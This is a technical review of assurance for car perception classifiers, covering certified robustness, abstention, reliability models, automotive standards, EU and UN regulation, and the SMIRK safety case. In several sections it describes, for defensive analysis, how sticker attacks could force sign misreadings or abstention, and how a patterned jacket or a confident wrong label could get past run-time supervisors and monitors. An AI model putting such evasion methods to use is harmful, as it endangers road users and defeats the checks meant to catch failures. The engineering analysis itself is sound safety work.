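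Their formula requires independent trials with a constant failure probability. When a common cause such as low sun affects the results, Werling and colleagues split the data by that cause and estimate each part separately. If only 50 of the 1,000 encounters had low sun and none of those 50 produced an error, the upper bound on the failure probability in low sun would be about 6%, even though the overall bound is 0.3%.

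A sticker stays on the sign throughout the approach, so it is a common cause of failure in every frame. Developers should therefore treat an attacked approach as one trial. Without evidence to the contrary, they should assume a sticker that forces abstention in one frame can do so in all of them.

Certificates allow a less pessimistic assumption for attacks within the budget. If a frame in the unaltered approach has a certified radius of 2ε, and the certifier meets the shrinkage condition given earlier, the attacker cannot force abstention in that frame. The developers can therefore use the share of recorded approaches that contain such a frame as a minimum rate of answered encounters, without assuming that the frames are independent. A smoothed classifier needs an extra margin for sampling error.

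### A reporting table, filled in for two systems

The table below shows what an assessor needs to know about a sign classifier that abstains when it finds no certificate. All figures are invented. Each system was tested on one crop from each of 10,000 encounters, and the developers did not use these data to choose any settings.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, certified | 7,000 | 7,000 |
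| Wrong label, certified | 20 | 300 |
| Right label, not certified | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Wrong label, not certified | 480 | 200 |
| Selective error (95% upper bound) | 0.28% (0.41%) | 4.1% (4.5%) |
| Abstention on unaltered signs | 29.8% | 27.0% |
| Worst-case abstention within the budget | 40% | 68% |
| Worst-case abstention with stickers | 100% (no guarantee) | 100% (no guarantee) |
| Abstention on 30 mph signs at night | 35% | 80% |
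| Encounters with no answer in 30 frames | 4% | 15% |
| Budget ε and distance measure | 0.141, ℓ2 | 0.141, ℓ2 |
| Allowed error per certificate, α | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Noisy copies per crop | 220 | 220 |
| Time limit per crop | 33 ms | 33 ms |

Readers need the last four rows to interpret the others, because the values in them affect how many signs the car can certify and how often a certificate may be false.

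Rates by class and condition show problems that can't be seen in an average. In Gogulapati's experiment, the network recognised 97.1% of the cars but only 83.7% of the cats, and confusions between cats and dogs accounted for 133 of its 708 errors. Traffic signs that differ by one digit could cause a similar concentration of errors.

Such detail requires a lot of data. Forty sign classes and three conditions give 120 combinations. Showing a selective error of at most 0.1% for each would take about 360,000 accepted signs in total, even if the classifier made no errors. For rare combinations, the developers can at least report the number of signs and the resulting bound, so that nobody mistakes "no errors" in 50 signs for a low error rate.

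Systems A and B both have a certified accuracy of 70% and a plain accuracy of 95%. System B abstains slightly less on unaltered signs, but it accepts 300 wrong labels, compared with 20 for System A, because more of its errors are certified. If the fallback sets a wrong speed in 5% of the cases it receives, the car uses a wrong speed about 169 times in 10,000 with System A and 435 times with System B.

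An attacker who stays within the budget can narrow this difference. Each system mislabels 500 unaltered signs, so the acceptance rule allows up to 500 accepted wrong labels for either one. But such an attacker can raise the abstention rate to 40% for System A and 68% for System B, so a fallback that can handle half of all signs would be enough only for System A.

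## From local robustness to a failure rate: the Liverpool reliability model

Selective error and worst-case abstention measure a classifier's performance on a test set. A safety engineer also needs to know how often the classifier will misread a sign on the roads where the car drives. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a model that calculates this failure rate from tests of local robustness, meaning the classifier's behaviour in a small region around each input tested. Most of the group worked at the University of Liverpool.

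### A weighted sum over small cells

The model estimates the probability of misclassification per random input, which Dong and colleagues call *pmi* and write λ. A random input is one drawn from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. The model divides all possible inputs into m small cells and adds up

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The count is against the true label, so a stable wrong answer raises λᵢ.

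Here is an invented example with only three cells, each much larger than the model's own:

| Cell | Frequency Opᵢ | Error rate λᵢ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.70 | 0.00001 | 0.000007 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| Low sun | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| All signs | 1 | | 0.00053 |

Low sun accounts for 5% of the signs and 94% of the errors. If the car abstains in low sun, the classifier's errors fall to about 0.00003 per sign. But if the fallback is wrong in 5% of the cases it receives, as in earlier examples, the abstentions add 0.0025 wrong speeds per sign, nearly five times the original failure rate. Abstaining in low sun helps only if the fallback is wrong on fewer than one in 100 of those signs.

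### Estimating the terms

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a public challenge from Siemens Mobility. The task is to classify points in a unit square and then bound the probability of misclassifying the next point.

The researchers first choose the cell size. Two inputs with different true labels should not share a cell, so they estimate from the data how close such inputs can be and make the cells smaller than that distance. This gives a grid of 250 by 250 cells.

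The second step estimates each Opᵢ by placing a smooth bump over every data point and adding the bumps up, a technique called kernel density estimation. This step assumes the data are a random sample of the inputs the classifier receives in operation. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption may not hold in practice, because developers usually collect equal amounts of training data for each class.

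For the third step, the program draws random points in each cell and counts the errors, on the assumption that real inputs are spread evenly within a cell. It takes the true label from the labelled data in the cell. If those labels conflict, it sets λᵢ to 1. If the cell is empty, it uses the label that the classifier returns most often.

Labelling an empty cell by majority vote can hide errors. If the classifier labels 95% of the cell "give way" when the correct label is "stop", the program treats "give way" as correct and records an error rate of 5% instead of 95%. The stated assumption that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell does not rule this out when there are many labels. With ten labels, an accuracy of 15% beats guessing, but a wrong label can still win the vote.

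The fourth step adds up the products and calculates the variance of the total, treating all the estimates as independent. Dong and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify. It cannot hold exactly, because the frequencies must add up to 1.

They applied the four steps to the Siemens data and to two synthetic datasets of the same kind:

| Data | Test error | Plain average of λᵢ | Estimated λ |
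|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens data, λ exceeds the plain average because errors cluster near the middle of the square, where points are most common and errors are therefore weighted more heavily.

The comparison with the test error is less reassuring. If the test points come from the operational profile, the error rate on them is itself an estimate of λ that requires no cells or votes. The model's estimate is lower in all three cases, once by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of these networks, but unless the test sets were very small or unrepresentative, the gap more likely means that the model misses errors, perhaps in the empty cells.

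The published upper bounds need correcting too. For the Siemens data, the 97.5% bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations, but the published number results from adding 1.96 times the listed variance. With the square root taken, the bound is about 0.0088. (If the column headed "variance" in fact lists standard deviations, the published bound is right.)

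### Too many cells in an image

Splitting each of the 3,072 values in a sign crop into two ranges would produce 2^3,072 cells, a number with 925 digits. No program can check them all, and nearly all of them contain no image that a camera would record.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier version of the model. It first compresses each image to a few numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images from such a summary. It then divides this smaller space into cells and tests only the most frequent ones. For the remaining cells, an assessor can assume the worst, λᵢ = 1, or use the average of the tested ones. Assuming the worst is safe but raises λ substantially. If the tested cells cover 99% of operation, the other 1% alone adds 0.01.

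Dong and colleagues use the compressed space only to estimate frequencies. They then take a ball of nearby images around each image in the dataset, test a random sample of k balls, and calculate

λ ≈ (w₁λ₁ + … + wₖλₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where the weight wᵢ is the estimated frequency at that image. Misclassified points can be extremely rare within a ball, so they estimate λᵢ with a method by Webb and colleagues that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with probability one in a million becomes about six successive events with probability one in ten, each of which takes few samples to measure.

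The results for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 include networks with adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked versions of the images instead of the originals. The last column gives the average size of the smallest change that DeepFool, an attack program, used to alter the label.

| Network | Ball radius | Test error | Estimated λ | Smallest change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
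| MNIST, normal training | 0.3 | 2.35% | 0.047% | 0.198 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 2.12% | 0.018% | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.1 | 8.54% | 31.5% | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 16.28% | 9.7% | 0.337 |

These estimates depend heavily on how the researchers construct the cells. Zhao and colleagues had reported a λ of 3.65% for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors, 77 times the later figure.

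The later formula also appears to count frequency twice. If the images are a random sample from operation, common kinds of image already account for more of the balls before the formula weights them by frequency. In the three-cell example, a sample of 100 signs would contain 70, 25 and 5 from the three cells. Their plain average gives the correct 0.00053. Weighting each sign by its cell's frequency gives 0.000065, about an eighth of the correct value. On MNIST, the plain average for the normally trained network was above the test error of 2.35%, so it was at least about 50 times the weighted estimate.

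An assessor should also check which images the balls are centred on, because the framework allows developers to use the training set. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 0.13% on its training set and 16.28% on new images.

### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

The first of the two robot studies simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a wave tank and then docks. The YOLOv3 detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The researchers collected the training images in a larger simulated pool. Each image had 196,608 values, which the autoencoder reduced to eight. The balls had a radius of 0.06. The researchers removed images with several labelled objects because the model needs one true label per cell.

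Dong and colleagues also used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to trace how a misclassification could lead the vehicle too close to the equipment. Analysts can use such a tree to derive a maximum λ for the classifier from a tolerable accident rate. Dong and colleagues suggest basing that rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but note that such records may be lacking. They therefore had an estimate of λ but no established target for it.

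The ground robot, a Jackal, had to detect five real traffic signs: stop, park, cycle, cross and one-way. In both studies the estimates stabilised as the number of sampled balls grew. Adversarial training lowered λ for the underwater vehicle but appeared to raise it for the ground robot. After this training, the robot's mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. A sign detector can thus become more robust but less reliable, and a robustness score alone would not have shown the loss of reliability.

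Both estimates concern a single function. Dong and colleagues leave the object's location, the timing of its first detection and its tracking to future work. They count only the first frame in which an object is large enough to recognise, so that successive inputs can be treated as independent.

### Inputs that arrive by chance and inputs that someone chooses

The sum assumes that nobody selects the inputs. In the three-cell example, if an attacker tampers only with signs facing the low sun, the error rate on those signs is 0.01, about 19 times the average. The frequencies then no longer matter, and the relevant figure is the largest λᵢ. Abstaining in low sun prevents these wrong labels, but the attacker can then force the car into its fallback every time.

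An attacker who can choose the exact pixel values is far more powerful. In clear daylight, one point in 100,000 gets a wrong label. Random inputs will rarely land on such a point, but an attacker can search for one and use it to make the classifier fail every time. λᵢ measures how much of the cell is misclassified, so a small λᵢ does not rule out an attack, which needs only one misclassified point within reach.

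The MNIST results show how large the difference can be. For the normally trained network, DeepFool's smallest changes averaged 0.198, which is inside the ball radius of 0.3. With that average, at most 66% of the images can have needed a change of 0.3 or more, so the attack succeeded inside the ball for at least a third of them. The reliability model's failure rate for the same network was 0.047%. The weighting explains part of the gap, but even the earlier estimate of 3.65% is far below a third.

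*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes whether a ball contains any adversarial example from what proportion of the ball is adversarial. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the proportion, because every practical application tolerates some risk and robustness to all changes of all inputs is very rarely achievable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for training networks to withstand most changes instead of all, which reduces accuracy less. Both arguments are sound for noise and weather but fail for an attacker, who will look for the exceptions. Dong and colleagues leave security as an undeveloped branch of their safety argument.

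A certificate still covers the worst case, because it holds however the attacker chooses the alteration within the budget. The average over crops is less dependable, because it changes with which crops the attacker targets. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the crops in clear daylight, 80% in rain and 20% in low sun are both correctly classified and certified at the budget. Certified accuracy is then 87.5%. An attacker who alters every sign the car meets can cause errors on at most 12.5% of them. An attacker who alters only signs in low sun could cause errors on up to 80% of those, and one who picks out the uncertified signs could reach 100%.

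Certificates can also enter the reliability model directly. Dong and colleagues suggest setting λᵢ from the share of a cell that a formal proof covers. They write that λᵢ should equal this share, but they must mean one minus the share. For images, this works only if the proof covers the entire cell. An ℓ∞ certificate that reaches 99% of the way to the edge of a 3,072-dimensional cell covers 0.99^3,072 of its volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴, so the conservative value of λᵢ is still almost exactly 1.

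### Later extensions and criticisms

Zhao (2026), one of the model's developers, explicitly separates reliability from protection against adversarial actions in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. He adds that a reliability claim needs further hazard and threat analyses before it can support a safety or security argument. He also warns that a small ℓp distance between two inputs does not establish that they pose the same task, which calls into question whether a small ball in pixel space is the right cell.

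Zhao also recommends using a set of plausible operational profiles when no single profile can be justified. If low sun could account for 3% to 10% of the signs, with clear daylight making up the difference, λ in the three-cell example would range from 0.00033 to 0.00103. Allowing every possible profile raises the upper end to 0.01, the figure for an attacker who can choose the cell but not the pixels. For variation inside a cell, he proposes a similar lower bound on robustness over several candidate distributions. This bound is not a certificate unless the candidates include the distribution the attacker chooses.

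*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to language models. Zhao reports that one model in that work scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, and that changing only the assumed mix of the two tests substantially changed its estimated reliability.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao co-authored, criticises the 2021 framework for concentrating on evidence from before deployment and not fully covering monitoring or adaptation in use. It also objects that engineers have to fill in the framework's argument templates by hand, which may not scale to a vehicle with many learned components, and that the framework's connection to a safety case for the whole system remains incomplete.

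Adding an estimated share of altered signs to the operational profile would not fix the omission of attacks, because that share can rise as soon as one attack works. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) argues that weaknesses in driving-perception networks lead to failures that neither safety analysis nor security analysis fully addresses alone, and proposes a workflow that combines the two. For the sign classifier, the safety analysis could use λ for signs nobody has altered, while the security analysis would have to start from the signs an attacker can reach and the alterations they can make.

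## What automotive standards and European law ask for

Car makers follow separate standards for accidental faults, for the limits of a function that works as designed, and for deliberate attacks. Other standards cover AI components, formal proofs and the safety case for a whole vehicle.

| Document | Subject | A question it raises for the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | What happens if a memory error corrupts the network's weights? |
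| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a function that works as designed but has limits | In what light and weather does the classifier misread signs, and how often is acceptable? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | What must the network and its training data achieve, and what evidence shows that they do? |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Who could alter a sign or its picture, and how easily? |
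| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Does the argument hold for the whole car, including its fallback? |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for assessing neural-network robustness | What exactly has the certifier proved, and for which inputs? |

### Faults, and failures without a fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur (exposure), and how easily people could prevent it (controllability). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. For illustration, suppose that a misread stop sign could kill someone and that the car encounters stop signs often. The level is D if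 nobody in the car is watching the road, C if a driver could normally brake in time, and B if braking in time would be easy. The lowest-risk combinations are rated QM (quality management) and have no integrity level.

ISO 26262 covers faults, but a classifier with sound hardware and correct code can still read a faded 30 speed-limit sign as a 60. Werling and colleagues explain that an analysis under the standard starts from a specification that engineers assume is safe and looks only for departures from it. If the specification omits potholes, the analysis will not consider them. Engineers are also supposed to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for perception. If a specification requires the car to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, enough testing will always turn up a violation.

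ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure. Abbaspour and colleagues show how it differs from ISO 26262, using a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software may mistake a similar road for a motorway and offer the feature there. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM, which means it has no integrity level, partly because the driver remains responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis used the same severity and controllability ratings but required a further assessment of the remaining risk. A sign classifier in a driver-assistance system could likewise have no integrity level and still need a full analysis of its misreadings.

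That analysis needs a criterion for acceptable risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles, such as being at least as safe as an existing system, or bringing safety benefits that outweigh the new risks. Developers then turn the criterion for the car into measurable targets for particular kinds of driving situation.

Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague about how to derive a component's target from the vehicle's target when the driver does not have to watch the road. They judge existing standards insufficient on their own to validate systems that allow this. Salay and colleagues found the same gap between detection rates and crash rates.

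### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), AI varies too much in its uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore sets out principles for developing an assurance argument for each project. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, and does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO lists the document as due for revision.

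The specification still has clauses relevant to certificates and abstention. They cover the role of quantitative targets, metrics and threshold design, safety measures during operation, and confidence in the software tools that support the safety work. A certifier seems to be such a tool, and the programming error in Leino and colleagues' certifier shows why developers need evidence that the tool is correct.

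Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's risk criterion into error rates for the AI component. They argue that the older standards do not explain how to do this for cars whose drivers may look away. Chen and colleagues describe ISO/TS 5083 as an overall framework for automated driving that builds on all three.

Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for the software that checks whether the car is on a suitable road. The software must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. This is an abstention threshold with a specified fallback, but the 0.80 is their illustrative figure, not a value from the standard.

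The example also shows how easily such requirements can go wrong. One sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors among the 180,000 classifications made in ten hours. The second limit therefore makes the first redundant, unless the developers count errors in different units, such as frames and encounters. None of the nine requirements limits how often the car may ask the driver to take over, so a developer could meet the confidence rule with a system that constantly hands over control.

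Their robustness requirement allows accuracy to fall by less than one percentage point under position errors of up to 5 metres, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather. These limits resemble a perturbation budget, but they cover ordinary disturbances rather than the worst case an attacker could find.

A run-time monitor has a similar weakness. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents a monitor and relates it to ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. The monitor checks that, within 30 metres, a pedestrian detector's confidence stays above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A violation can trigger a controlled stop, a switch to a backup system or a reduction in speed. The detector failed the safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult simulated scenarios, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is consistent with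 an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

In both failures the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule against this confusion, but their formula uses the pedestrian's true label, which a car on the road doesn't have. A successful sticker attack could also produce a steady, confident wrong label, which a monitor that checks only for falling confidence would miss.

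### The budget and the hazard may come from different teams

ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity threats, which ISO 21448 excludes. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify what an attacker could damage, describe possible attacks, and rate each attack by its impact, which includes harm to people, and its feasibility. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment the attack requires.

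An altered traffic sign is a security threat that affects safety. The security team can estimate who might put stickers on a sign and how large the stickers could be. The safety team can work out whether a car that misreads "30" as "80" would have time to slow down, and what the fallback would do. The machine-learning engineers need both results to choose a robustness certificate.

One perturbation budget is unlikely to cover all the threats. Stickers require a patch certificate. Developers would need to justify an ℓ2 budget of 0.141 for an attacker who has broken into the car's image processing, because someone who can rewrite the image has no obvious reason to make only tiny changes. They might argue that another check would detect larger changes, but they would then need evidence for that check.

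The safety calculations also depend on the security analysis. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never missed the pedestrian, another missed once and the third missed twice. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is about 0.000011.

If an attacker can reliably blind the sensor that had no failures, both remaining sensors have to work, and the same formula gives a failure probability of about 0.005, which is 455 times the original figure. The original figure may be right for chance failures, but it doesn't apply to encounters an attacker has prepared. Sign reading has less redundancy even without an attack, because radar cannot read the digits on a speed-limit sign. An independent check would usually have to come from the map.

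UL 4600 could help connect the two analyses because it concerns the safety case for the complete autonomous product. ISO/IEC 24029-2 has a narrower use, providing a methodology for choosing and applying formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks in any industry. A developer could use it to organise the certification work, but the security team would still need to specify which changes the proof should cover.

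### Deriving a radius and an abstention rate

ISO's scope statement and introduction for ISO/PAS 8800 include no certified radius, perturbation budget or acceptable abstention rate. Nothing in the scopes of the other five standards suggests that they set one either. But a scope is only a summary, and the ISO/PAS 8800 clause on threshold design is an obvious place for guidance on such numbers. Developers should check the full clauses before claiming in an assurance case that no standard sets a value.

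If the clauses contain no value, the developers have to derive one from the risk they are willing to accept. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car passes one speed-limit sign per kilometre and that one in every 100 wrong speed limits leads to such an event. The car may then adopt the wrong limit at no more than one sign in 10,000. If the classifier answered every time, the developers would need about 30,000 sign encounters without an error to show this with 95% confidence.

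Errors by the fallback count towards the same limit. If the map is wrong for 5% of the signs it supplies, the car can abstain on at most 0.2% of signs, even with a classifier that never makes a mistake. If the car abstains on 30% of signs, as the certified classifiers in several earlier examples did, the map can be wrong for at most one in 3,000 of those signs. An acceptable abstention rate therefore depends on how accurate the fallback is, so a standard could hardly set one rate for every car.

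This target does not determine the radius, because an average over all kilometres driven does not limit failures at the signs an attacker chooses. The developers would have to add a separate requirement for altered signs and base its perturbation budget on the security analysis.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. It also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and adversarial examples.

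Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, robustness certificates could count as a measure against adversarial examples, and abstention followed by a safe action could count as a fail-safe plan. But the article does not specify how much robustness is "appropriate".

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only indirectly to type-approved cars. In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval under Regulation (EU) 2018/858 before it can sell a new type of car. The AI Act exempts AI in products under that regulation from most of its provisions, so Article 15 does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Any deadline for the sign classifier would therefore have to come from vehicle legislation, not from the dates on which the Act's high-risk duties begin.

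Requirements also reach European cars through UN regulations. The European Commission (2025) explains in a legislative proposal that the type-approval regulation incorporates UN vehicle regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two international instruments for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation, listed as number 185 on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. According to that site, the vehicles it covers include cars, buses and goods vehicles. The other is a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries under a different treaty, including the United States.

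UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that Regulation 185 would enter into force in about a month. That seems too early, because the treaty gives countries six months from notification to object, which makes early 2027 more likely. According to the United Nations' notice to the treaty's members (2026), a country can also accept a regulation but decline to apply it from the starting date.

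Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests (including simulations), and evidence that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk. They will also have to monitor its performance on the road and equip each vehicle to record safety-relevant data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a comprehensive safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely.

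The rules do not reduce safety to a single number, a point the law firm Sidley makes about the draft Global Technical Regulation in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that both drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A certified accuracy or an abstention rate could therefore be evidence in the safety case, but the manufacturer would have to explain why the figure is good enough.

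UN News reports that the UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Most drivers would recognise the stop signs in the 2017 experiments despite the stickers, so a car that classified them as speed limit signs would fall short of that standard in this case. Whether an approval authority would count deliberate tampering against the car is a matter of interpretation. The working group was still reviewing a guidance and interpretation document in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

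Cybersecurity has its own UN regulation, No. 155, with a separate approval process, so the same sign attack could appear in two approval files, with the size of the stickers in one and the hazard analysis in the other. If the hazard analysis relies on the map to correct misread signs, someone also has to ask the security team whether an attacker could choose the signs where the map is wrong. GlobalAutoRegs describes guidance under which an authority shares its cybersecurity information with other authorities at least 14 days before granting a first approval, so that they can comment.

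## From the SMIRK safety case to an argument that includes attack

A manufacturer that seeks approval under the new UN rules will have to present a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a public example. The safety case covers the pedestrian-recognition component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator and that its developers warn against using in a real vehicle. They believe theirs was the first complete and open safety case for a machine-learning component in driver assistance.

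### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK uses a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector with about 7.5 million parameters. The detector draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.448.

A supervisor, an autoencoder that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data. The compression removes about 97% of the data, so the network should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. The supervisor rejects the detection if the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt values exceeds 0.004. A set of rules also rejects physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the detection passes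 every check.

The simulated world is deliberately simple. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or walking or running in a straight line at a constant speed. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios, and five geometric shapes, such as cones and pyramids, serve as unfamiliar objects. The developers divided the human figures among three datasets, so no figure used for final verification had appeared in training.

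The table shows four of the requirements and the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in 99% of five-image sequences, within 80 m | 99.87% | 97.7% |

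The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the supervisor solved that problem. But with the supervisor, SMIRK fails the last requirement as written. In their results, Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 97% to these sequences instead of 99%, and so conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. An assessor would have to determine which limit the safety analysis supports.

### Which pedestrians the supervisor rejected

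Within 80 metres, the supervisor removed 307 false detections and rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians. Of those 2,762 images, 2,546 contained an adult man. The only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker, while the figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes.

Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 92,592 images within 50 metres should show the construction worker. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 8% of those images, above the 7% limit, although the average for all the figures was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked children separately as the most difficult group and found a miss rate of only 0.81%.

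The developers had little warning of this. On their internal test data, which showed two other figures in casual and business-casual clothes, the same supervisor rejected only 21 correctly detected pedestrians. They had set the threshold of 0.004 at roughly the level where the supervisor rejected as many validation images as there were unfamiliar objects in the validation set. This method ignores the consequences of rejecting a real pedestrian.

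The developers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and avoided 23 of the 25 collisions. In one of the two collisions that occurred, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. SMIRK never braked for a shape in the 13 scenarios or in 13 slightly varied repeats. Even if these 26 tests with shapes were independent random draws, they would be consistent with a false-braking rate of up to 11%.

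### What the car does after a rejection

After the supervisor rejects a pedestrian, SMIRK does not brake and the driver remains in control. The developers based this choice on a hazard workshop. They judged that a driver could usually compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but had almost no chance of counteracting unnecessary emergency braking. A driverless car could not use this fallback, because nobody would be there to brake for the pedestrian.

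Once the supervisor rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as unfamiliar in every later frame, so a single rejection before braking starts can disable emergency braking for that pedestrian. An attacker could exploit this with a jacket whose pattern the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The construction worker's ordinary clothes apparently had this effect in some images.

Borg and colleagues excluded such attacks from the safety case because ISO 21448, the standard they followed, also excludes them. They gave security a low priority and planned to study attacks on SMIRK later.

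The supervisor is also unlikely to detect faint changes. Suppose a similar supervisor, with the same threshold and pixel values between 0 and 1, guarded the sign classifier. An attack that used the whole ℓ2 budget of 0.141 would cause a mean squared change of about 0.0000065 across the 3,072 values, roughly 1/600 of the threshold. Unless the change also disrupted the reconstruction, the supervisor would almost certainly accept the crop.

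### AMLAS in use

Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a standard pattern of claims and support the claims with documents. SMIRK's case uses 34 of these documents, including test results, requirements and records of formal reviews.

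At the verification stage, for example, the main claim is that the network meets its safety requirements. The evidence is a set of tests run by engineers who did not develop the network, on data that the developers had not used. Borg and colleagues chose tests over formal proofs, which they considered less mature for a network as complex as YOLOv5.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, locate it to within 1.2 metres, and report a non-existent stop sign on the car's route in fewer than 1% of frames. A robustness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, different light levels, damaged signs and signs up to 50% obscured.

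This list contains no deliberate attack. Mud that hides half a sign covers more of it than most stickers would, but nobody designed the mud to produce a particular wrong label. Good results on dirty signs are therefore weak evidence about stickers. Developers who use AMLAS could add attacks to the robustness requirements, but they would then need a different kind of evidence.

### Evidence needs an argument of its own

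In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined why a test result should make anyone believe a claim about a car. The claim concerns the probability that the network keeps a safety guarantee on all inputs that meet certain assumptions. The evidence is a measurement on a sample, such as the share of tests passed. The developers therefore rely on an implication:

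measurement on the sample > its target ⇒ probability that the guarantee holds > the required probability.

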